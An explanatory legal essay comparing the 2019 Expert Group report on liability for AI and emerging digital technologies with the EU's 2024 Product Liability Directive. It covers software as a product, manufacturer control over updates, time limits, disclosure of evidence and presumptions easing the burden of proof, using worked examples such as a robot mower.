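# How the 2019 Expert Group Report on AI Liability Shaped the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive

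## What did the expert group propose, and how did its ideas reach the directive?

Product liability law determines who pays when a defective product injures someone or damages their property. The European Union has had common rules on this since 1985, when it adopted Directive 85/374/EEC (the 1985 directive). In October 2024 it replaced them with the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024; "the 2024 directive"), which expressly covers software. In November 2019, a panel of independent experts, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, had published 34 numbered findings on who should pay when artificial intelligence (AI), connected devices and similar technologies cause harm. Several articles of the 2024 directive resemble parts of that earlier text, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019; "the 2019 report").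 The resemblance alone does not show that the report influenced the directive, but documents that the EU institutions produced in between provide some of the evidence.

### Fault, strict liability and proof

Most compensation law in Europe is based on fault, so the victim has to show that somebody acted intentionally or carelessly and that this conduct caused the harm. Strict liability removes the first requirement, and a person has to pay because they run a certain risk or make a certain product, however careful they were. One accident can give rise to both kinds of claim. The European Commission's *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives the example of a car crash, after which the victim typically has a strict liability claim against the owner, a fault claim against the driver and, if the car was defective, a claim against its producer.

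The burden of proof determines which side loses when a court cannot establish a fact, and it usually falls on the claimant. The expert group noted that most civil-law countries traditionally require the claimant to prove a fact to near certainty, while common-law countries require a probability above 50%. A claimant who falls just short of the standard gets nothing. The group illustrated the difficulty of proof with a smoke detector that fails to sound during a fire. Anyone can see bad wiring, but finding a firmware fault requires someone to analyse the code and how it works with the hardware. If the software has also learned from data since the sale, the cost of experts may deter the victim from suing.

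An EU directive sets a result that member states must achieve through their own laws, so an injured person sues in a national court under national law. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive on liability for defective products* (2022) justifies the choice of a directive by saying that product liability rules interact closely with national civil codes. Member states still have little freedom here, because Article 3 of the 2024 directive forbids national rules that are stricter or laxer than its own unless another article allows them.

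### The 1985 rule and its gaps

Under the 1985 directive, a producer pays for the damage that a defective product causes, even if the producer was not at fault. The claimant must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) explains that a product is any movable thing, including electricity, and is defective if it lacks the safety that people may reasonably expect. Producers include component makers, importers and firms that put their brand on someone else's goods. Damage to consumer property counts only above €500, and liability ends ten years after the producer put the product into circulation. Producers are not liable if the defect probably arose after they put the product into circulation, or if scientific and technical knowledge at that time did not allow anyone to discover it (the development-risk defence).

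In its chapter on product liability, the expert group attributed most of the problems to the 1985 directive's drafters having thought of a product as a material object that the producer sells once and then no longer controls. Software doesn't fit that description well, and lawyers disagreed over whether it was a product at all, and whether the answer should differ for software built into a device and software supplied separately. Downloads also raised a practical problem, because when an update comes straight from a company outside the European Economic Area, there is typically no importer, and the victim may have nobody in Europe to sue.

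The 1985 directive also tied liability to the day the product entered circulation, so a victim had no claim over anything the producer added later through an update, and the producer had no duty under the directive to monitor products after sale. The group could not say whether an unpredictable decision by a system that keeps learning would count as a defect. Even if it did, the development-risk defence might excuse the producer, and the group expected that defence to matter much more for sophisticated AI. Complexity and opacity made defects and causation harder to prove. It was also unclear whether a victim could recover for lost data, which may not be an "item of property" under the directive.

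### The group and its 34 findings

The Commission set up the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies in March 2018 with two formations. The New Technologies Formation, which had 16 members, wrote the 2019 report, and "the expert group" here means that formation alone. The Product Liability Formation supplied institutional observers. The New Technologies Formation first met in June 2018 and met nine more times up to May 2019. It worked with technical specialists on concrete cases involving autonomous cars, smart homes, blockchain, healthcare applications, drones, and algorithmic decisions in finance and other sectors.

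The Commission had asked the expert group whether existing liability rules still suited a market with AI, advanced robotics and connected devices. The group could recommend changes to any national or EU law, as long as they concerned liability outside contract and not safety standards. This mandate was much broader than the 1985 directive, and only findings 13 to 15 of the 2019 report deal directly with the strict liability of producers. That limits how much of the report could have ended up in a product liability law.

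The expert group found that digital technologies are complex, opaque and open to change, and that existing law may leave their victims worse off than victims of conventional technology (findings 1 to 4). It wanted fault and strict liability to continue side by side and saw no need to give machines legal personality (findings 5 to 8). It proposed strict liability for operators of technology that may typically cause significant harm outside private spaces, defining operators as those who control the risk of running the technology and benefit from running it (findings 9 to 12). Producers would be strictly liable for defective products in tangible or digital form, including defects that appear after sale while the producer still controls updates (findings 13 to 15). The group also proposed duties of care and would hold an operator liable for an autonomous system roughly as an employer is liable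 for a human helper (findings 16 to 19). On evidence, it proposed built-in logging and easing or reversing the burden of proof in defined situations (findings 20 to 27). The last findings cover the victim's own contribution to the harm, cases with several defendants, damaged data, compulsory insurance and compensation funds (findings 28 to 34).

### The paper trail, 2020 to 2024

On 9 January 2020, Dirk Staudenmayer, head of the contract law unit in the Commission's justice department, told the European Parliament's legal affairs committee that the 2019 report was not the Commission's official position and that the Commission did not yet have one. This account comes from *Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a short notice by Eurosmart, a digital-security trade association.

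Six weeks later, on 19 February 2020, the European Commission published a report that cited the expert group by name on three proposals. The first would shift the burden of proving fault and causation onto operators who break cybersecurity or other safety rules. The second would impose strict liability for operating AI, such as delivery robots and drones, that exposes the public to serious risks. The third concerned defendants who have not logged the relevant data or will not share it. All three passages are mainly about national liability law. The Commission also suggested that the 1985 directive's definition of "product" needed clarifying for software and that its notion of "putting into circulation" could be revisited, but it did not cite the group on either point.

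The conclusion contains a closer match. The expert group had written in its summary that new technologies may make it harder to compensate victims in every justified case, that the allocation of liability may be "unfair or inefficient", and that "to rectify this" certain adjustments were necessary. The European Commission repeated the argument in the same order, used both of those phrases, and cited page 3 of the 2019 report in a footnote. But it said that adjustments "could be considered", where the group had called them necessary, and it named the 1985 directive among the laws to adjust. This is very direct evidence of borrowing, but the passage only describes the problem and contains no rule that a legislator could copy.

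The European Parliament had separately asked for legislation on liability for robots and AI in February 2017, a year before the expert group existed. On 20 October 2020, it passed a resolution recommending a civil liability regime for AI. The European Commission later described its proposal as answering Parliament's calls "in large part".

The formal revision began on 30 June 2021 with an inception impact assessment, the Commission's early notice of planned legislation. In it, the European Commission (2021) presented the initiative as a response to shortcomings it had identified when evaluating the 1985 directive, and to challenges from new technologies and the circular economy (repair, refurbishment and reuse). A twelve-week public consultation drew 291 responses. Most stakeholders wanted clarification that software is a product, although most of industry preferred non-binding guidance to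 a new law. A majority opposed removing the development-risk defence, which the expert group had wanted to exclude for emerging digital technologies (finding 14).

On 28 September 2022 the Commission published its proposal, COM(2022) 495, together with the impact assessment. Both documents introduce the 2019 report in nearly the same sentence: the 2018 evaluation had found the shortcomings, and the White Paper on AI, the Commission's February 2020 report and the expert group's report had "further analysed" them for digital technologies. The sentence does not link the expert group's report to any particular finding or article.

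In a second acknowledgement in the proposal, the European Commission named two studies by consultants as its main sources of expertise. It added that the Expert Group, which it dated "2018-2020", had given it the views of academics, businesses, consumer bodies and member states' authorities. The New Technologies Formation stopped meeting in May 2019, so those dates indicate that the Commission meant the wider group, which had two formations. It did not specify there which formation supplied what. In its commentary on the proposal's first two chapters, which contain the definitions and the core liability rules, the Commission credited a 2008 decision on product legislation and the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, but did not mention the 2019 report.

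Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then settled the text in informal talks. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) records that the Council undertook on 24 January 2024 to accept the agreed version, that Parliament voted on 12 March, and that Parliament approved a linguistically corrected text on 17 September. The directive is dated 23 October 2024. Recitals 3 and 4 give the reasons for the revision, including new technologies, global supply chains, difficulties of proof and recent case law. Neither names the expert group, but recitals seldom credit advisers, so the omission is weak evidence against the group's influence.

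### Rival sources and shared authors

The Commission had identified much of the problem before the expert group first met. In its May 2018 evaluation of the 1985 directive, it made three main criticisms, which it restated in 2022: it was unclear how to apply the old definitions to software and smart devices, claimants struggled to prove complex cases, and the rules restricted claims too much. The expert group wrote that key concepts of the 1985 directive no longer matched the risks of digital technology, and acknowledged in a footnote that the Commission had already recognised this in a 2018 report.

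In an April 2018 staff paper on liability for emerging digital technologies, the European Commission recalled an earlier promise to check whether product liability rules were fit for connected and autonomous systems. So the expert group cannot have put a review of the 1985 directive on the agenda, and it was not the first to notice that software was a problem. Any distinct effect it had on the 2024 directive must lie in the solutions it proposed, such as tying liability to control over updates or attaching consequences to missing evidence.

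Ideas can also reach legislators through people, without any citation. The clearest candidate for this route is the European Law Institute, an association of jurists that drafts model laws. According to the Institute's *ELI Feedback on the EC Proposal for a Revised Product Liability Directive*, a working group under Bernhard A. Koch answered the Commission's consultation on civil liability, then developed a complete draft directive from a tentative text by one of its members, Christiane Wendehorst. Koch's comparative studies of tort law appear in at least five footnotes of the 2019 report, so the two projects overlap in scholarship. The Institute's council approved the draft on 5 July 2022, only twelve weeks before the Commission published its own proposal, so the consultation response had a better chance of shaping that proposal than the draft did.

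### Where the law stands in December 2026

The 2024 directive entered into force on 8 December 2024 and gave member states until 9 December 2026 to transpose it into national law, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A drafting error left products first placed on the market or put into service on 9 December 2026 under neither directive, because Article 2(1) applied the new rules only after that date and Article 21 kept the 1985 directive in force only for products placed before it. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025), published in the Official Journal on 7 May 2026, corrects this by changing "9 December" to "8 December" in Article 2(1).

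The 1985 directive will continue to apply to every product placed on the market before 9 December 2026. Because it allows ten years for claims, courts may still receive new cases under it in 2036.

Transposition was running late in the summer of 2026. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists three countries as finished: Hungary, whose parliament acted in December 2025, then Lithuania in June 2026 and Croatia in July. Twelve more had drafts. Germany, the Netherlands and Slovakia were furthest along and aimed to adopt their laws in the autumn; the other nine were Belgium, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Poland, Slovenia and Sweden. Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia and Romania had taken first steps without publishing a draft, and Reed Smith found no public movement in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

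Delay disadvantages claimants because a directive binds states, and an injured person cannot enforce it directly against a private company. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as the wording allows. A claimant whose case needs more than that has to wait for the legislature to act.

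## Is software a product, and who answers for its updates?

In finding 13, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies proposed treating digital products like tangible ones. It relied on functional equivalence, the principle that the law should treat two things similarly when they do the same job, and argued that digital content now does much of what physical goods did when legislators wrote the 1985 directive. The usual reasons for holding producers liable also apply to software: they share the risks of a business as well as its profits, they can spread the cost of an accident across all their buyers, and they have a reason to prevent harm.

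The group considered software supplied separately from a device as well as programs built into it. Its examples were a control app the user downloads to a phone, a security update that arrives over the air, and a cloud navigation service that runs for as long as the product is in use.

### Apps, cloud software and AI systems

Article 4(1) of the 2024 directive lists software as a product, along with electricity, raw materials and digital manufacturing files (such as the design file that tells a 3D printer what to make). Recital 13 gives operating systems, firmware, apps and AI systems as examples of software. Software counts as a product whether it is stored on a device, runs in the cloud or is supplied by subscription. Its developer counts as a manufacturer, as does any provider of an AI system under the EU's AI Act. That Act did not exist in 2019, so the directive's link to it cannot have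 come from the expert group.

Several manufacturers can therefore be liable for one accident. If a firm writes navigation software for another company's robot and a software error injures someone, Article 8(1) makes both firms liable, provided the robot's maker built the software into the robot or agreed to its use.

Many devices also depend on a service that runs elsewhere. Article 4(3) calls this a related service if the product needs it to perform one or more of its functions. Article 4(4) classes related services as components, so a manufacturer answers for those within its control. Recital 17 gives as examples live traffic data for a navigation system, a health service that reads a device's sensors, temperature control for a smart fridge, and a voice assistant.

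The traffic data example closely resembles the expert group's cloud navigation example, but this is weak evidence of borrowing. Directive (EU) 2019/771 on the sale of goods, which the EU adopted six months before the 2019 report came out, already included the example of traffic data in a navigation system and the test of whether goods could perform their functions without the digital service. The expert group cited that directive and wrote that its own proposals for producers followed much the same logic.

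### What the directive leaves out

Services as such are not products. Recital 17 also excludes internet access from related services, because the manufacturer of a connected device does not control the network. But a device that becomes dangerous when the connection drops may be defective.

Recital 13 does not count information as a product, and this exclusion covers the content of e-books and media files and the "mere source code" of software. The same recital says software can cause damage through its execution, which may explain the distinction, since a text has no effect until somebody reads it and acts. The distinction will be hard to apply to chatbots. A chatbot is software, but if a user follows its bad medical advice, the harm comes from information, and the directive doesn't specify whether to treat the case as one of software or of information.

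Article 2(2) of the Directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Under recital 14, contributing code or posting it in an open repository does not normally count as putting it on the market. The exclusion does not apply if the supplier charges for the software, or takes personal data and uses it for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A company that builds free software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software, but the volunteers who wrote it are not (recital 15).

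None of the 34 findings contains a comparable exclusion, and neither do the expert group's two chapters on product liability. The group's term "digital content" also seems broad enough to include an e-book. For open source, the practical difference is probably small, because the group described the 1985 directive as covering products that a producer puts into circulation for economic purposes or in the course of business, and it did not propose to change that. Lawmakers therefore seem to have worked out a detail that the group had not considered, and I would not read the exclusion as a rejection of finding 13.

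### Control after the sale

Finding 14 deals with defects that appear after the sale, while the producer still controls updates. The group's commentary covers defective digital parts or services added after the sale with the producer's assent, and the lack of updates needed to keep the product as safe as people expect.

The 2024 directive arrives at a similar rule by way of an exception to a defence. Under Article 11(1)(c), a company escapes liability if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when the product was placed on the market, or that it arose afterwards. This is essentially the 1985 defence, and it suits a hammer or a ladder, which the maker cannot alter once it has left the factory. Article 11(2) withdraws the defence if the defect is due to any of these, provided it is within the manufacturer's control:

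- a related service;
- software, including updates and upgrades;
- a lack of updates or upgrades necessary to maintain safety;
- a substantial modification of the product.

Article 4(5) defines manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control when it supplies a component or update, modifies the product, or authorises or consents to someone else doing so. It also has control if it is able to supply updates, directly or through a third party. Under recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit an add-on.

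Recital 50 illustrates this with a smart television that the seller presents as including a video app, which the buyer has to download from another company's website. If the app is defective, the television's manufacturer is liable alongside the app's manufacturer, even though the defect arose after the sale.

The directive's rule on updates matches the 2019 report more closely than its definition of a product does. Both texts tie continuing liability to control over updates, extend it to digital parts that a third party supplies with the manufacturer's agreement, and cover failure to supply updates needed for safety. The directive's test is arguably wider, because it requires only that the manufacturer *could* supply updates, whereas the expert group wrote of a producer that "remains in charge" of providing them.

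Control also affects what counts as a defect. A court must consider when the product was placed on the market or, if the manufacturer kept control, when that control ended (Article 7(2)(e)). Safety expectations can therefore rise during the product's life. Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026) describes this later reference point as one of the directive's key innovations. However, a product is not defective merely because a better version or an update exists (Article 7(3)).

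Article 7(2)(c) requires courts to consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects it. Under Recital 32, people may expect manufacturers to design algorithms that prevent hazardous behaviour, and a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This settles a question the expert group had left open under the 1985 directive. Recital 50 includes machine-learning algorithms in the software for which a manufacturer remains liable after sale. If a device learns entirely on its own and the manufacturer cannot update it, a claimant may have to argue that the original design was defective because it allowed dangerous learning.

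The withdrawal of the defence applies to every "economic operator", including importers. So if a manufacturer on another continent sends a faulty update to a device, the device's EU importer appears to be liable too. This addresses part of the expert group's worry about updates from abroad. It doesn't help someone injured by an app downloaded directly from a foreign developer with no importer or authorised representative in the EU, unless a distributor or online platform meets the conditions in Article 8(3) and (4).

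### Updates that never arrive

According to the expert group's commentary on finding 14, a producer is liable for failing to provide an update only during the period in which a separate duty requires it to provide updates. The group did not specify that period but pointed to the 2019 directive on the sale of goods, under which sellers are responsible for updates for as long as a consumer may reasonably expect them.

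Article 11(2)(c) contains no such condition, and recital 51 states that the directive imposes no obligation to provide updates. The two are consistent because a manufacturer can end support without breaching the directive, but may still have to pay if the product becomes unsafe for lack of an update and injures someone. Recital 51 makes an exception for matters beyond the manufacturer's control, such as an owner who does not install the update.

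Another law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, requires manufacturers of many connected products to supply security updates. Under Article 13(8), the manufacturer must set a support period of at least five years, or the expected period of use if that is shorter. As Freshfields explains, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, even in products already in circulation, but the rest of the Act applies only from 11 December 2027.

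The Act attaches a definite period to the expert group's condition. Suppose a manufacturer sells a connected device in January 2028 with a support period that ends in January 2033. In 2035 an attacker exploits a newly discovered weakness to make the device injure its owner. Under the expert group's formula, if no other law required updates, the manufacturer's obligation has ended and the missing update cannot support a claim. Under the 2024 directive, however, a manufacturer that can still send updates cannot rely on the defence that the defect arose after sale, and the attacker's involvement does not reduce its liability (Article 13(1)).

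The owner in this example would still have to show that the device was less safe than the public may expect. A court could consider the device's expected lifespan and the date a lawful support period ended. I doubt that announcing that date on the box would be enough by itself, because under recital 31 warnings and other product information cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer might also try to end its control by shutting down its update system, but the owner could then argue that it had sold a connected device that could not be kept safe as it aged.

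During the support period, the Act helps claimants more directly, since Article 7(2)(f) of the Directive makes safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements part of the test for a defect. In guidance on the Act published on 27 July 2026, the Commission accepted that manufacturers may delay fixing a known vulnerability if the balance of risks justifies it, but not solely because of cost or commercial strategy. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that such guidance is not legally binding. Freshfields advises companies to document decisions to delay a fix because the records can support a future defence. Such records may well help against an accusation of negligence, but they are less useful in a product liability claim, where a careful decision to wait is no defence if the product was unsafe.

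### A robot mower in 2029

Suppose a manufacturer places a robot mower on the EU market in January 2027. It works well for two years. In spring 2029 the manufacturer sends an update with an error that stops the mower from recognising people, and the mower injures a neighbour.

The 1985 directive will not govern this mower, but under it the neighbour would probably lose. The producer could show that the mower was safe in January 2027 and that the defect arose later. The neighbour might reply that the update was a separate product that entered circulation in 2029, which would reopen the dispute over whether software is a product. Otherwise, the neighbour would need a claim under national law. The expert group noted that in most member states general tort law may make a producer liable for its updates, but the victim usually has to prove that the producer failed to take proper care.

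Under the 2019 report, the producer would be strictly liable because the mower's software counts as part of the product (finding 13) and the producer still controlled the updates when the defect appeared (finding 14).

The 2024 directive leads to the same result in more steps. The mower is a product, and the update is a component that the manufacturer supplied, so the update is within the manufacturer's control (Article 4(1), (4) and (5)). A mower that cannot recognise people lacks the safety that the public may expect (Article 7). Under Article 11(2)(b), the manufacturer cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect did not exist in January 2027. The neighbour still has to prove the defect and that it caused the injury.

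Now suppose the manufacturer sent a corrected update within days and the mower's owner ignored it. If the owner is the one injured, a court may reduce or refuse compensation (Article 13(2) and recital 55). The neighbour should still be able to recover full compensation from the manufacturer, because a third party's omission does not reduce the manufacturer's liability.

The Cyber Resilience Act would add little here. Linklaters, discussing the draft guidance, notes that products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 come under the Act's regime only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. A mower placed on the market in January 2027 therefore has no minimum support period under the Act, although the manufacturer is liable for the updates it does send.

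### The same mower in 2037

If the faulty update came in 2036 and the injury in June 2037, the manufacturer would still control the software, and Article 11(2) would still remove its defence. But Article 17 ends the right to compensation ten years after the product was placed on the market, unless the injured person has already started proceedings. For this mower, that period runs out in January 2037, five months before the injury. The 25-year extension is for personal injuries that are slow to emerge, so it would not cover a cut foot.

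The neighbour's best argument is that the update was a substantial modification, which would start a new ten-year period. Under recital 40, that period starts when the modification is actually made, so the neighbour would have until 2046. Under Article 4(18), whether the update qualifies depends first on EU or national product safety rules. If these set no threshold, the update must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and must also create a new hazard, change the existing one or increase the risk.

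An update that turned the mower into a snow plough might well count as a substantial modification. A routine bug fix that accidentally disabled its sensors is harder to classify. It would make the mower more dangerous and arguably change its performance, but under recital 58, updates short of a substantial modification leave the original period running. The victim's claim could therefore depend on how much the update was meant to change, even if a botched bug fix caused the same injury. Continuous learning can also amount to a substantial modification under recital 40, and a court would then also have to date a change that may have happened gradually.

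Cybersecurity law may influence where courts draw this line. According to Linklaters, the test in the draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act is whether a software update introduces new threat vectors or materially alters existing attack scenarios. That test is about attacks, but an update can disable a mower's sensors without making the mower easier to hack.

The neighbour could also argue that, since software is now a product, the 2036 update has its own ten-year period, separate from the mower's. Recital 58 refers only to the period for "the original product", so it does not rule this out. But if every update started a new ten-year period, the special rule for substantial modifications would be largely unnecessary for software, so courts may well resist the argument.

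The expert group did not address the problem, and in none of its 34 findings did it propose changing the ten-year limit in the 1985 directive. If that limit had still applied alongside finding 14, the neighbour would also have been too late to claim under the group's scheme. Article 2(4)(b) of the 2024 directive preserves other claims under national law, so the neighbour could still sue the manufacturer for negligence if the national time limit allowed it.

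## How can an injured person prove a defect and its effect?

The 2019 report and the 2024 directive both generally leave the burden of proof on the claimant. Finding 25 of the report requires the claimant to prove causation, and Article 10(1) of the directive keeps the 1985 rule that the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Both texts also make exceptions to help claimants.

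Some of these exceptions are reversals of the burden of proof and others are rebuttable presumptions. Under a reversal, the manufacturer must prove that the product was not defective, and it loses if the court cannot tell. Under a presumption, the claimant first proves some other fact, such as the breach of a safety rule, and the court then infers the defect unless the manufacturer disproves it. Because the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies also attached conditions to its reversals, the label matters less in practice than how much the claimant must show before the burden moves.

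Under the 1985 directive, national courts could already use some presumptions, but fully reversing the burden of proof needed new legislation. In *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), a case about vaccine damage, the EU's Court of Justice allowed French courts to presume causation. The expert group noted that a full reversal would have infringed the directive.

| Situation | 2019 report | 2024 directive |
|---|---|---|
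| Evidence is missing or withheld | If a log is missing or withheld, the court presumes what it would have proved (finding 22) | If the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes a defect (Article 10(2)(a)) |
| The product breaches a safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The defendant must disprove causation, fault or defect (finding 24) | The court presumes a defect (Article 10(2)(b)) |
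| The product obviously malfunctions | No separate finding | The court presumes a defect (Article 10(2)(c)) |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect | A known defect is one reason to ease proof of causation (finding 26) | The court presumes the causal link (Article 10(3)) |
| Proof is very difficult | The producer must disprove the defect (finding 15), and a court may ease proof of causation (finding 26) | The court presumes a defect, the causal link or both, if the claimant shows that they are likely (Article 10(4)) |

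The defendant may rebut any of the directive's presumptions (Article 10(5)). No court has applied them yet.

### Logs and court-ordered disclosure

Digital technology can record an accident in great detail. In finding 20, the expert group proposed requiring producers to build in logging if the records are typically essential for finding out what happened, and if logging is proportionate to its cost, the risk and the effect on other people's rights. Autonomous cars would need logs, because road accidents are frequent and serious and the equipment adds little to the price of a car. An AI-equipped doll would not need them, because logging would mean recording children's conversations, and the group thought better security was the right way to deal with hackers. Logging would also have to respect data protection and trade secrets (finding 21).

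If the log is missing, or the victim cannot get reasonable access to it, the court presumes that it would have proved the victim's point (finding 22). The group's example is a crash between two autonomous cars that had exchanged signals about which should enter a lane first. If the owner of one car refuses to hand over its data, the court presumes that her car signalled the other to go first and then went ahead anyway.

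Under Article 9 of the directive, once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the defendant must disclose the relevant evidence already at its disposal. For AI, this covers more than logs. *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (Rimkutė, 2025) gives training data and internal performance records as examples. The defendant may also have to create a new document by compiling or classifying the evidence it has (recital 42), and a court can require it to present complex material in an understandable form (Article 9(6)).

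Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and courts must consider the protection of trade secrets. They can restrict who sees a document or attends a hearing, or allow access only to a redacted version (recital 45).

A manufacturer cannot, however, disclose a log it never kept. Under Recital 46, the court should presume a defect if EU or national law requires a product to have logging and it has none. Where no law requires logging, a manufacturer that records nothing may be better placed in court than one that keeps full records and has to hand them over. Finding 22 would have removed that advantage wherever finding 20 called for a log.

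The directive's sanction is also narrower, because withholding evidence leads only to a presumption of defect. Suppose the withheld data would have shown whether the product was involved in the accident. A court applying finding 22 would presume that it was, whereas the directive still requires the claimant to prove causation or find another presumption that covers it.

Article 9 also does not require people outside the lawsuit to disclose evidence. If the injured driver in the two-car example sued the manufacturer of the other car, the driver could not compel disclosure of data that only that car's owner held, unless national law allowed it (recital 43).

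The European Law Institute pointed out that people often need evidence before they can decide whether to sue, and whom. It suggested extending the Commission's proposed disclosure rule to the stage before trial, but the final text only preserves any national rules on pre-trial disclosure (Article 9(7)). In a country without such rules, an injured person may have to sue before they can get the evidence they need to make that decision.

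### Breach of a safety rule

The expert group considered whether breaching a safety rule should count against the defendant or complying with one should count in its favour. It chose the first option (finding 24) because this did more to help victims prove their cases. It also thought technology changes too fast for compliance with existing rules to show that a provider did everything it should have. Only rules adopted by lawmakers would count, not technical standards that develop in practice.

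Article 10(2)(b) takes the same approach but covers only the defect. Both texts also require that the safety rule was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, so a breach of a rule against electric shocks would not help someone whose files a hacker deleted. The similarity is weak evidence that the report influenced the 2024 directive, because the group observed that many countries already applied a comparable principle in their national versions of the 1985 directive.

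According to Wagner (2024), courts can find a product defective even when it meets every applicable safety rule. Compliance is a defence for the manufacturer only if obeying the law made the product defective (Article 11(1)(d) and recital 49).

The group's Illustration 18 shows why it matters whether a breach also affects proof of causation. In this example, a new law on the cybersecurity of connected household equipment is designed to prevent hacking and the resulting harm. Someone hacks a victim's home Wi-Fi in a way typical of security gaps in such equipment. The victim can prove that a water kettle made by company P breached the law, but not that the hacker got in through the kettle rather than, say, the doorbell.

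Under finding 24, proving the breach is enough to shift the burden of proof on causation to P. P must then prove that a different device caused the damage, and loses if nobody can tell which device did.

Under the directive, the victim must establish the defect and causation separately. The breach creates a presumption that the kettle was defective. The victim may not need this presumption, because Article 7(1) also defines a product as defective if it lacks the safety required by law. If a court applies that definition directly, P cannot defend itself by arguing that the kettle was safe enough anyway.

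To prove causation, the victim can rely on Article 10(3), under which a court presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect. Courts should judge what is typical mainly by similar cases (recital 47), and this hack was typical of insecure household devices. P would then have to show that the hacker used the doorbell, as under finding 24. But P could also argue that a presumed defect is not an "established" one, as Article 10(3) requires, or that the damage was no more typical of a faulty kettle than of a faulty doorbell. Neither argument would have been available under finding 24.

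Even if the victim wins on both points, a hacked network is not in itself damage that the directive covers. Article 6 limits compensation to death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. If the hacker deletes the family's photographs, the victim can claim the cost of recovering them, though there may be no loss if a back-up exists (recital 20). If the hacker publishes the photographs or uses a stolen password to empty a bank account, the victim probably cannot claim compensation under the directive, because invasions of privacy and purely financial losses do not trigger liability by themselves (recital 24).

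Wagner defends both exclusions. Courts have to weigh privacy against freedom of speech and information, and a test based on a product's features is badly suited to that. The group's kettle illustration does not specify what harm the hacker did, so the claim might fail under the directive for a reason unrelated to proof.

Sometimes the accident itself is enough evidence of a defect. Under Article 10(2)(c), a court presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances. Recital 46 gives the example of an exploding glass bottle, and Rimkutė gives the example of a cleaning robot that suddenly accelerates into its user.

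None of the expert group's findings proposes this rule, but the group described a similar, older rule in negligence law. In an 1863 English case, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a pedestrian, who did not have to prove carelessness because barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses.

Recital 30, which also draws on case law, allows a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes the 2015 *Boston Scientific* judgment, in which the Court of Justice accepted similar reasoning for pacemakers from a group with an unusually high failure rate.

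### When proof is too difficult

Finding 15 applies once a claimant has proved that an emerging digital technology caused the harm. If it would be disproportionately difficult or expensive to establish how safe the product should have been, or to prove that it was less safe than that, the producer must prove that it was not defective. The expert group's reason was that the producer has much easier access to the relevant facts.

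Article 10(4) starts from a similar requirement, that the claimant face "excessive difficulties" in proving the defect, the causal link or both, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity. Recital 48 gives machine learning, innovative medical devices, and the link between a medicine and an illness as examples. The claimant must argue that the difficulties exist but need not prove them, and in an AI case need not explain how the system works.

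The claimant must also show that the defect or the causal link is likely. In recital 48, the European Parliament and Council explain that this lower standard of proof keeps the distribution of risk fair "while avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof".

To see the difference, suppose a robot mower has injured someone and the only dispute is whether it was defective. After hearing all the evidence, the court thinks there is a 60% chance that it was, or, in another version of the case, a 40% chance. Neither text sets a percentage, but the European Law Institute took "likely" in the 2022 proposal to mean 51%. The table below uses that figure and is based on the assumption that a manufacturer has to meet the same standard of proof that a claimant normally would.

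| Chance of a defect | Rule | If courts require near certainty | If courts require more than 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Ordinary burden of proof | Manufacturer wins | Claimant wins |
| 60% | Finding 15 | Claimant wins | Claimant wins |
| 60% | Article 10(4) | Claimant wins | Claimant wins |
| 40% | Ordinary burden of proof | Manufacturer wins | Manufacturer wins |
| 40% | Finding 15 | Claimant wins | Manufacturer wins |
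| 40% | Article 10(4) | Manufacturer wins | Manufacturer wins |

The two texts give different results only when the chance that the mower was defective is 40%, and only in a country that requires near certainty. In that case, finding 15 would make the manufacturer liable because a 60% chance that the mower was sound is not enough to prove the manufacturer's case. Under Article 10(4), the presumption would not arise.

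In a country where a claimant only has to show a probability above 50%, Article 10(4) makes no difference in this example, because a claimant who can show that a defect is likely has already met that standard. It should therefore matter mainly in civil-law countries, where a claimant who shows a 60% probability would otherwise lose.

### Several possible causes

On causation, the expert group was more cautious than on defects. It worried that recommending a specific measure would interfere with national procedure, so finding 26 only lists factors that may justify easing the claimant's burden:

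- how likely it is that the technology contributed to the harm;
- how likely it is that either the technology or another cause within the same sphere was responsible;
- the risk from a known defect, even if its actual effect is unclear;
- how far anyone can trace and understand the technology's processes afterwards;
- how accessible and comprehensible its data are;
- the kind and degree of harm.

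Parts of this list have counterparts in the directive, where they are binding rules. A known defect can lead to a presumption of causation under Article 10(3), and likelihood and opacity both matter under Article 10(4). If the conditions are met, a national court "shall presume" the causal link. The directive therefore goes further than the report on causation, but it requires more of claimants in proving a defect than finding 15 does.

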